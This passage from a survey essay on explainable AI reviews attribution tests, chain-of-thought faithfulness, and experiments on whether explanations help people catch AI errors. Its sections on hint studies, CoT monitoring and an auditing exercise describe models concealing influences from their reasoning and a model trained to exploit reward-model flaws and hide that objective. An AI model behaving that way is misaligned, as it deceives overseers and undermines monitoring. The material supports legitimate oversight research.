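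A method that fails the test is unsuitable for finding faults in a model, but passing shows only that the heatmap depends on the model in some way. Researchers still use the test as a first check on new methods, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) set a harder test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a shortcut to every training image in one category. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the images of children who had not reached puberty. For other networks, the shortcut was stripes or a blurred background.

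The researchers then confirmed the fault. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to other images switched its answer to the matching category more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

A perfect heatmap for a faulty network would highlight only the tag. The table shows how closely the real heatmaps resembled that ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. It also gives the scores for normal networks that were given the same tagged images but did not rely on the tag.

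| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty network | Hand X-rays, normal network | Dogs, faulty network | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but they highlighted it almost as much when the network did not, and in one case more. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Guided BackProp, which had failed the randomisation test, scored highest on the faulty networks, perhaps because a tag has sharp edges. None of the methods reliably exposed the blurred background.

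A tester who does not suspect the tag may look only at images without one, where a heatmap has no tag to highlight. Most methods gave noticeably different heatmaps for faulty and normal networks on such images, but a tester who has only the faulty network cannot compare them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score methods on unknown shortcuts and concludes, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

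Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. Among those who knew which shortcuts to look for, only one method, TCAV, brought the median down to 2. TCAV measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user names, so it is useful only to someone who already suspects a problem.

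These results complicate the story of the horse classifier and its source tag. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that the case encouraged the belief that highlighted features are informative for the task, when a feature may be highlighted simply because it stands out. The proof that the horse classifier's fault was real came from cutting out the tag rather than from the highlighting.

### Limits that mathematicians have proved

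Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large class of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, has a more basic problem than the planted-shortcut results establish, since those results could mean only that current methods need improvement. These methods are "complete", meaning that the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison cases. They are also "linear", meaning that if a model simply adds up separate scores for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own score.

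A model whose only input is temperature illustrates the problem. It gives a patient with a temperature of 38°C a 0.60 probability of illness, while its average over all patients is 0.40. A complete method must attribute the whole 0.20 difference to temperature, the only input. But above 38°C the estimate might rise, or it might fall because the model associates higher fevers with a different disease. The attribution is the same in both cases, as long as the model gives 0.60 at 38°C and averages 0.40.

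Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this. For almost any behaviour near the case of interest, they can construct a model that behaves that way and still receives any attribution they choose, by altering what it does elsewhere. A user who tries to infer the behaviour from the attribution has some chance of detecting it when it is present (the sensitivity) and some chance of ruling it out when it is absent (the specificity). In the worst case,

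sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

and tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5. A positive attribution therefore does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect.

The theorem requires a flexible model, such as a neural network of reasonable size, and features that take more than a few values, so it does not cover the on-off cues in the Shapley example. It also concerns the worst case, and trained networks might be easier to interpret, so the researchers tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, including the gradient and LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the results are weaker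 evidence about whether a heatmap can pick out a whole tag.

As a remedy, they suggest deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times. For example, a tester can vary ten pixels of a watermark and watch the output to find out whether the model responds to them. If the output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response over 90% of the time with no false alarms. This is a larger version of the erase-and-rerun test, and it also requires the tester to suspect the watermark first.

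Correlated features create a different difficulty. Suppose a scanner leaves both a corner mark and a dark border on every image. Depending on the random starting weights, training might produce a model that uses the mark or an equally accurate one that uses the border. A feature ranking that is faithful to each model will differ between the two. A ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one of them or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, in a computer-checked Lean proof, that no ranking avoids this choice. For a hospital with one fixed model, the changing ranking isn't a defect, because the models differ. It becomes misleading if someone reads the ranking as a fact about pneumonia or expects it to stay the same after retraining.

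### Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A person refused a loan wants to know something more specific than which features the model used. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should make a lender reverse a decision by the lender's own standards. In their account, a lender wants to accept people who will repay, and accepts anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold. A refusal can be wrong because the applicant would have repaid, or because the model's estimate of her probability of repaying was wrong given her data.

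An explanation may conflict with common sense, as when LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. Even if common sense is right, the conflict proves only that the model's estimates are wrong for some applicants similar to her. The model could overrate people who ask for slightly more and still be right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove comparable results for counterfactuals and for Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient to fix the model's answer in similar cases. Most models are wrong about some similar applicants, so a lender could admit the error and keep the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that one version of Shapley values may not reliably reveal even an error about similar applicants, because it relies on the model's output for very different ones.

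They suggest the applicant could instead show that the lender's information about her is false and that the model would accept her with the correct information. She could also present relevant facts that the model did not use, much as a student accused of cheating might show a professor earlier drafts.

The third kind of evidence is disagreement between equally good models. A lender could train 100 models by the same procedure, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights. If 70 reject the applicant and 30 accept her, at least 30 are wrong, whichever answer is correct. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about her. An applicant can use that figure without knowing how any of the models work.

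Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European data protection law already gives people some rights to such evidence. If so, explanations of the model's reasoning are only part of what someone like CK needs to contest a credit assessment.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects post hoc explanations on principle. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and people could use the explanation instead, so any simpler explanation must differ from the model somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user doesn't know when.

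An explanation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the program of racial bias. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple model can use race to imitate a program that doesn't use it. COMPAS is secret, so outsiders cannot read it to check whether it uses race.

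Her third example is a photograph of a husky. Heatmaps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look almost the same. Researchers usually publish only the heatmap for the correct answer, so readers can't compare the two.

Rudin recommends inherently interpretable models instead. She reports that three rules based on age and the number of past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. In a project to predict electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

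Several philosophers have answered that an explanation can be inexact and still useful. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that natural scientists routinely and deliberately distort their theories and models, so the task is to distinguish helpful simplifications from deceptive ones. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post hoc explanation simplifies the black box.

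The comparison is only partly convincing. A doctor can see exactly what a simple model of pneumonia will predict for each patient, even if the prediction is wrong. But when a stand-in model is wrong about the black box, it gives the doctor false information about the system it was meant to explain.

Rudin's argument applies to explanations of a whole model, but an explanation of one output doesn't have to reproduce everything else the model does. For example, the statement "Erasing the mark would lower this estimate from 0.80 to 0.40" can be completely true and still be much simpler than the network. Rudin is right that a typical post hoc explanation isn't guaranteed to be true, but some explanations can be checked. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that post hoc methods can give people some grasp of how parts of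 a model's behaviour are connected, but not an understanding of why it behaves as it does.

Her alternative has been hard to apply to language models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attempts it, and argues that post hoc methods could work in principle but offer no guarantees, because ordinary training rewards only good predictions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applied attribution to language models' wrong answers on several benchmarks. A substantial share of the errors in mathematics remained unexplained even after the researchers traced them through the model's internal states.

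### Whether a chain of thought mentions the hint

A language model's chain of thought looks like a ready-made explanation of its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought treat them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers in its sample.

To test whether a model's chain of thought reveals what influenced its answer, researchers usually ask the model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the hint points to a wrong answer and the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 and found that models often followed hints without mentioning them.

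Those models had no special training in reasoning. Newer ones learn to write long chains of thought through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, and this seems to have made their explanations more faithful. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without such training. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 results Young summarises, measured lower rates of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

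Young tested 12 models with openly available weights on 498 questions and six kinds of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believed a certain answer was correct. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young used two methods to measure how often they acknowledged the hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged every case, and separately, a program searched for key phrases and passed unclear cases to three other language models.

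| Model | Acknowledged the hint, according to Claude | According to the second method |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
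| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |

A model's faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is measured, so a single percentage means little without the details of the test. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by one method and seventh by the other, and DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39%, 59% and 75% in three studies. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than those of Chen and colleagues, that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and that the model itself may have changed.

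How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. Claude judged that they acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answers, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. Model size had little effect on the rate.

A person who reads only the final answer learns much less. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

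Hints in real use may be harder to spot than a professor's opinion stated in the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. The information came either in the user's message or from a tool, as when an AI agent looks through email. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the preference.

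The researchers recorded how often a model's answer matched the preference and, when it did, how often the model stated in its chain of thought that it had decided to adapt to it. For example, if half of a model's answers match and it states the decision in 60% of those, then 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 20%, of all its answers match without a stated decision. All 15 models stated the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from a message, and less often when they had to infer it. The gap between tool and message ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap. Some answers may have matched by chance, so a match without a stated decision is not always evidence of a hidden influence.

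*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains of thought even on ordinary questions with no planted hint, though they were less common in models trained to reason.

### When the reasoning has to be written down

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is B" without working anything out in writing, so its chain of thought need not mention the hint. METR, an evaluation organisation, reasoned that harder hints would show up more in the chain of thought. For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, its researchers chose mathematics problems that the models failed in ten out of ten attempts, and supplied hints ranging from the bare answer to puzzles that took several steps to solve. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice letters, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the hint.

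METR collected 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without a chain of thought. In all but three, the chain of thought either mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of working it out. This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests, because a model could attribute the numbers to a dream and still pass if it wrote out the calculation. When METR required the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, the models often failed, even with complex clues.

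The looser standard may be enough for monitoring, though. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the chains of thought and judge whether each solution had relied on a clue. It correctly identified 99.3% of the runs that had and 96.2% of those that had not. It still detected about 99% of clue use with the easiest clues, where chains of thought were often unfaithful in the strict sense.

At those rates, the monitor would still raise many false alarms if misbehaviour were rare. If 100 of 10,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 of the others, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have led them to mention the clues more often.

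The hint tests and METR's results are compatible. A model can leave a simple influence, such as a user's politics, out of its chain of thought, but it is much harder for a current model to carry out a complicated plan without writing some of it down. The chain of thought is therefore more useful for detecting elaborate sabotage than bias.

### Searching for a hidden objective

The exercise Amodei described in his essay was closer to a real investigation than a hint test, in which researchers know what they are looking for. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that score models' answers during training, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

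The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The successful teams examined internal features with sparse autoencoders, tried unusual prompts and searched the training data. That data included documents about the flaws the model had learned to exploit, so a team could make much progress with a text search. The exercise shows that access matters, but not how much the interpretability tools contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to give otherwise similar teams the same data and let only some of them examine the model's internals.

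### Changing a model's behaviour from the inside

Finding the feature behind a fault doesn't necessarily provide the best way to correct it. With emergent misalignment, ordinary further training worked too.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025, compared such methods directly by using them to make two of Google's Gemma models bring a given concept into their answers. A language model scored each answer on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a zero on any of these gave a total of zero. This rule penalises strong steering that fills an answer with the concept but ruins it in other ways. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Steering with features from sparse autoencoders did much worse than either.

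For ordinary changes in behaviour, developers had more control when they did not steer the model's internal features. Internal steering might do better at removing a fault that nobody has identified, which is harder to request in words than adding a harmless concept. It might also do better where users may be able to override a prompt with one of their own. AxBench did not test either situation.

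## Experiments on whether explanations help lay users catch AI errors

Developers can test an explanation by altering the model or its input, but people who use a system's advice usually cannot. They see an answer with an explanation and must decide whether to accept the answer. Researchers have run many experiments on whether explanations help people make this decision well. Most participants have been lay users, often students or crowd workers, because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit.

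### How to isolate the effect of an explanation

In the simplest design, researchers randomly assign people to two groups that get the same tasks and the same AI advice, but only one group also gets explanations. The researchers know the right answers and include some wrong advice so that there are errors to catch. They record how often participants reach the right answer, and usually also ask them how much they trust the system or how confident they feel.

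Two rates determine people's accuracy: how often they agree with right advice, and how often they replace wrong advice with the right answer (error recovery). If the AI is right in a share a of cases, then

accuracy = a × (agreement with right advice) + (1 − a) × (error recovery).

Experiments on catching AI errors need to report results for right and wrong advice separately, because an explanation can raise people's overall accuracy while making them catch fewer errors. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, and people agree with 70% of its right answers and correct 50% of its errors. Their accuracy is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. If an explanation makes them more willing to accept any advice, they might agree with 90% of the right answers but correct only 20% of the errors. Their accuracy would rise to 76%, although they would correct fewer than half as many errors.

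Comparing people who get explained advice with people who get no AI help is even more misleading. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) collected results from earlier experiments in which explanations had been credited with better decisions. Three of these experiments show the problem.

| Task | People alone | People with AI and explanations | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
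| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 73% | 75% |
| Predicting the nutritional content of food | 46% | 74% | 75% |

People did better with the AI's explained advice than on their own, but the AI alone did better still. Participants could have improved just as much by ignoring the explanations and copying the AI more often. To tell whether the explanations helped, an experiment also needs a group that sees the same advice without them.

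### Visual puzzles and law school questions

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in three experiments with science and engineering students, who all earned money for each right answer.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. They answered each puzzle alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for a smaller network trained on such puzzles. They saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

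| Stage | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Participants became more accurate after seeing the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only after they read the explanation, which did not improve their accuracy further. If the researchers had measured only confidence, the explanation would have looked like the useful part. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a small benefit. No group got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra look may account for some of the added confidence.

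The second experiment gave ten difficult puzzles to five groups of 20 students. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Students without AI help scored 24.6%, and the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them. Students who saw Claude's explanations agreed with 84.2% of its right answers and answered correctly on 16.2% of the puzzles it got wrong, so their overall accuracy was 0.6 × 84.2% + 0.4 × 16.2% = 57.0%. Students who saw only the AI's answer did about as well, so the explanations do not appear to account for the 32-point gain over the group without AI.

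Another group saw the probability that the AI gave to each of the eight options. These students recovered 30 of the 80 wrong answers they received (37.5%), against 13 of 80 in the group with Claude's explanations. However, the differences in error recovery across the AI groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = .055), and groups of 20 give imprecise estimates. The two groups also got their advice from different AIs, one from Claude and the other from the smaller network. The researchers chose each group's ten puzzles separately to get six right answers and four wrong ones, so one group's errors may have been easier to spot.

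The third experiment used ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Each group again had 20 students, and six of the ten answers, this time from ChatGPT-5, were again right. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues, who had adapted them from a test preparation book.

| What students saw | Agreement with right answers | Error recovery | Accuracy |
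|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The accuracy figures follow from the two rates:

- With ChatGPT-5's explanations, 0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% = 72.5%.
- With the answer only, 0.6 × 62.5% + 0.4 × 27.5% = 48.5%.

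Of the 24 points gained, 16 came from accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from correcting more of its wrong ones. Blind trust cannot explain this gain, because people who always follow the AI correct no errors and score exactly 60%. Only the group with ChatGPT-5's explanations scored higher than that. These students still failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers they received.

This is the strongest recent evidence that explanations can help lay users catch errors, but it has weaknesses. The article prints the same test result for error recovery as for accuracy, probably because of a copying mistake, so it is unclear how reliable the difference in error recovery is. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't show that students did better with the AI than they would have alone. The explanations also differed in kind from those for the puzzles. The researchers asked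 ChatGPT-5 to comment on every answer option, which let the law school group compare the cases for different answers, but they asked Claude to explain only the option it had chosen.

### More agreement, whether or not the AI is right

Larger experiments have mostly found that explanations make people more likely to agree with the AI but no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

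In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a person earned more than a certain amount, and the other half predicted whether a pupil would pass a course. All of them saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

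The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase with moderately persuasive explanations was close to significant. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing, but they slowed people down. The researchers had expected reliance to rise and accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive.

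Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately and found that a substantial part of the extra reliance came from people following wrong predictions more often. This would explain why accuracy stayed the same. If an AI is right 70% of the time, accepting 5 percentage points more of its right answers raises accuracy by 3.5 points, and accepting 12 points more of its wrong ones lowers it by 3.6. The analysis was not planned in advance, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

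In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did improve accuracy a little. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable. The AI, based on GPT-5.1, used photographs and technical details and was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, and others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the details. Half of each group got written explanations.

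The researchers counted reliance as appropriate whenever the final decision was right. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points for people who saw the overall verdict and by 3.8 points for people who saw all three. The combined effect was statistically significant in the researchers' planned one-sided test (p = .025).

The gain came from people accepting right advice more often (74.6% of the time with explanations, up from 69.9% without), not from catching more errors. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance. All four groups scored between 61.8% and 66.9%, so each would have done better by accepting every verdict. Overall, about two-thirds of the advice that participants overrode was right. In these conditions, almost anything that increases agreement with the AI improves accuracy. If people had been more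 reliable than the AI, the same increase could have made their decisions worse.

Showing the separate verdicts also had a drawback, because people treated agreement between them as evidence that the AI was right. Mishra and colleagues had selected the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the photographs and the details led to the same verdict, so agreement was not evidence of this. When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted 80.0% of right advice, up from 70.8%, but overrode only 25.0% of wrong advice, down from 37.5%. When they could see that the verdicts conflicted, their decisions hardly changed.

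Bansal and colleagues had described the basic pattern several years earlier. To test explanations fairly, they chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people could gain a lot by knowing when to trust the AI but little by copying it. Crowd workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered LSAT questions. Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words or phrases.

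On beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI alone scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and adding highlights to explain the AI's answer gave 88%. The AI also helped people on the other two tasks, and explanations again added no significant further benefit. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

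The book reviews were an exception, because the highlights improved accuracy on them by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to be wary of it. In another version, when the AI's confidence was low, it also highlighted evidence for the answer it had rejected. This made people less inclined to follow doubtful advice but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

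Explanations may fail to help people tell correct AI suggestions from wrong ones partly because people barely read them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. The researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong option inside one of the explanations, and 87% of the participants shown it did not follow it. This does not prove that they ignored explanations in general, because the instruction came with the easiest case, in which the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But participants spent less than five seconds on their final choice in nearly half of all cases, and they took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

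Written explanations persuaded people with no experience of AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. These people switched to the AI's answer 73.3% of the time when they had first chosen correctly and the AI was wrong, and 76.7% of the time when they had first chosen wrongly and the AI was right. People with experience of AI switched to wrong answers less often after a written explanation (36.9%), but they also accepted fewer corrections (51.1%). Spillner and colleagues found these patterns after their original plan for the study had failed, so other researchers would need to confirm them.

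### What happens when checking is cheap

If people skip explanations because reading them is not worth the effort, explanations that save effort should work better. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people in total, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people choose whether to overrely on an AI by weighing the effort of checking it against the risk of accepting a wrong answer.

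Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the suggested route as a coloured line on the maze. In small mazes of 10 by 10 squares, where finding the exit takes little more effort than following the line, the line made no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. In large mazes of 50 by 50 squares, where searching for the exit is laborious, people who saw the line accepted wrong suggestions less often and were more accurate. The researchers had predicted a benefit in medium-sized mazes too, but did not find one.

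Other people then received the same routes in words ("left, up, right, up" and so on) and had to trace each step themselves. They accepted wrong exits more often than those who saw the coloured line, and about as often as those who got no explanation.

In another version, the line turned blue where the AI's route went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. In a further experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when each right answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. Both results fit the idea that people weigh effort against reward.

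These mazes were unusually favourable to explanations because the researchers drew every wrong route so that it crossed a wall, which gave users visible proof of the error. Real explanations seldom provide such proof. In tests by Adebayo and colleagues, for instance, heatmaps highlighted a planted tag almost as strongly when the network didn't rely on it as when it did.

Another approach is to make people think even when it doesn't seem worth the effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Two groups saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also saw a warning when the AI was uncertain. Of three other groups, one had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, one had to wait 30 seconds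 for it, and one had to click a button to request it.

People who met an obstacle accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the explained suggestion at once, though they still accepted some they would have avoided without AI. They also least liked the designs that worked best. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy mental effort, so such designs could widen the gap between them and everyone else. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the obstacles also made people accept less of the AI's correct advice.

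This experiment shows that the timing of advice matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the explanations, because every group with AI help received them and no group saw the suggestion alone. People who think first might do just as well with an unexplained suggestion. (The next section includes a test of thinking first with physicians.)

### Whether explanations help when people can verify the answer

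*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that results are mixed because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. Computer science makes a similar distinction between finding a solution and checking one. Finding a way through a large maze can take a long search, but anyone can check a proposed route by following it. In such cases, the AI can do the slow search and leave the quick check to a person.

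Most explanations tested in experiments do not let the reader check the AI's answer. For example, a list of the features that influenced a prediction about a defendant describes how the model reached its answer, but gives the reader no way to check whether the defendant will commit another crime. If the list matches what the reader already believes, it may only make the prediction more convincing.

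On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's actual reasoning hardly matters for a single decision. A valid route through a maze proves that an exit is correct even if the AI found the exit some other way. Users can't verify a prediction about a defendant from a list of the features the model used, even if the list is faithful. Fok and Weld apply this argument only to people deciding one case at a time with an AI's advice. They accept that explanations of the model's reasoning may help developers find its faults.

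Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer and whether people and AI together did better than either alone.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Results | Did people and AI together beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | Yes, in all 5 |
| No | 21 | No, in all 21 |
| No | 3 | Yes, but they also did so without explanations |

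The five successes include the mazes and the trivia questions for which the AI showed supporting text. The pattern is neat enough to call for some caution. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the experiments were complete, and it is easy to call an explanation verifiable once it is known to have helped. Whether a person and an AI together outperform either alone also depends on how good each is to begin with, so it does not directly measure what the explanation added.

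Several of the results in this section fit the hypothesis. People predicting incomes, exam results or car prices could not use an explanation to check the answer, and explanations did not help them catch more errors. In the mazes, people caught more errors with the coloured line, which made checking quick, but not with the written directions, which made it slow.

The LSAT results are harder to fit into Fok and Weld's account. Their table classes written explanations of LSAT questions as not allowing verification, and Bansal and colleagues had found no significant benefit from such explanations. But Cohen and colleagues later found a large benefit from ChatGPT-5's explanations. If this were because readers could verify the explanations by going back to the passage, the expert explanations should also have helped a good deal, but they did not in either experiment.

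The difference may come from how the explanations presented wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues wrote an argument for each wrong option in the same style as the explanation of the right one. ChatGPT-5 instead had to describe briefly how each option related to the question, so weak options may still have looked weak. If so, verification depends on the wording of the explanation as well as on the type of task. Fok and Weld allow for this by treating verification as a matter of degree, but nobody has compared the two kinds of explanation with everything else held constant.

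*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) reports an experiment in which 274 people identified birds from photographs, with a reference picture of each possible species. They named the species, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right in 7 of 12 cases. Its explanation highlighted features of the bird, showed two similar photographs from its training data, or did both.

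| Explanation | First answer right | Final answer right | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 88.8% |
| Highlighted features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 72.7% |

People identifying birds did no better with explanations than without them, although the hypothesis might seem to predict a benefit, since people can check a bird's species against a picture. When the AI was wrong, those who saw similar photographs gave up right answers more often. The same photographs appeared to help people understand the model's predictions, but that understanding did not protect them from its errors.

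This result is consistent with the hypothesis if the explanation itself has to make checking easier. Everyone had the reference pictures, including the group without explanations. The similar photographs showed which images the model treated as alike, but they had no species names and so added no evidence about the bird's species.

The visual puzzles are a less clear case. Claude's explanations described the logic of the pattern, and a student could in principle check each claim against the panels. The students who read them still had the lowest error recovery of any group, but the differences were not significant. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating words back into shapes and positions takes a lot of effort, which would make these explanations similar to the written directions for the mazes.

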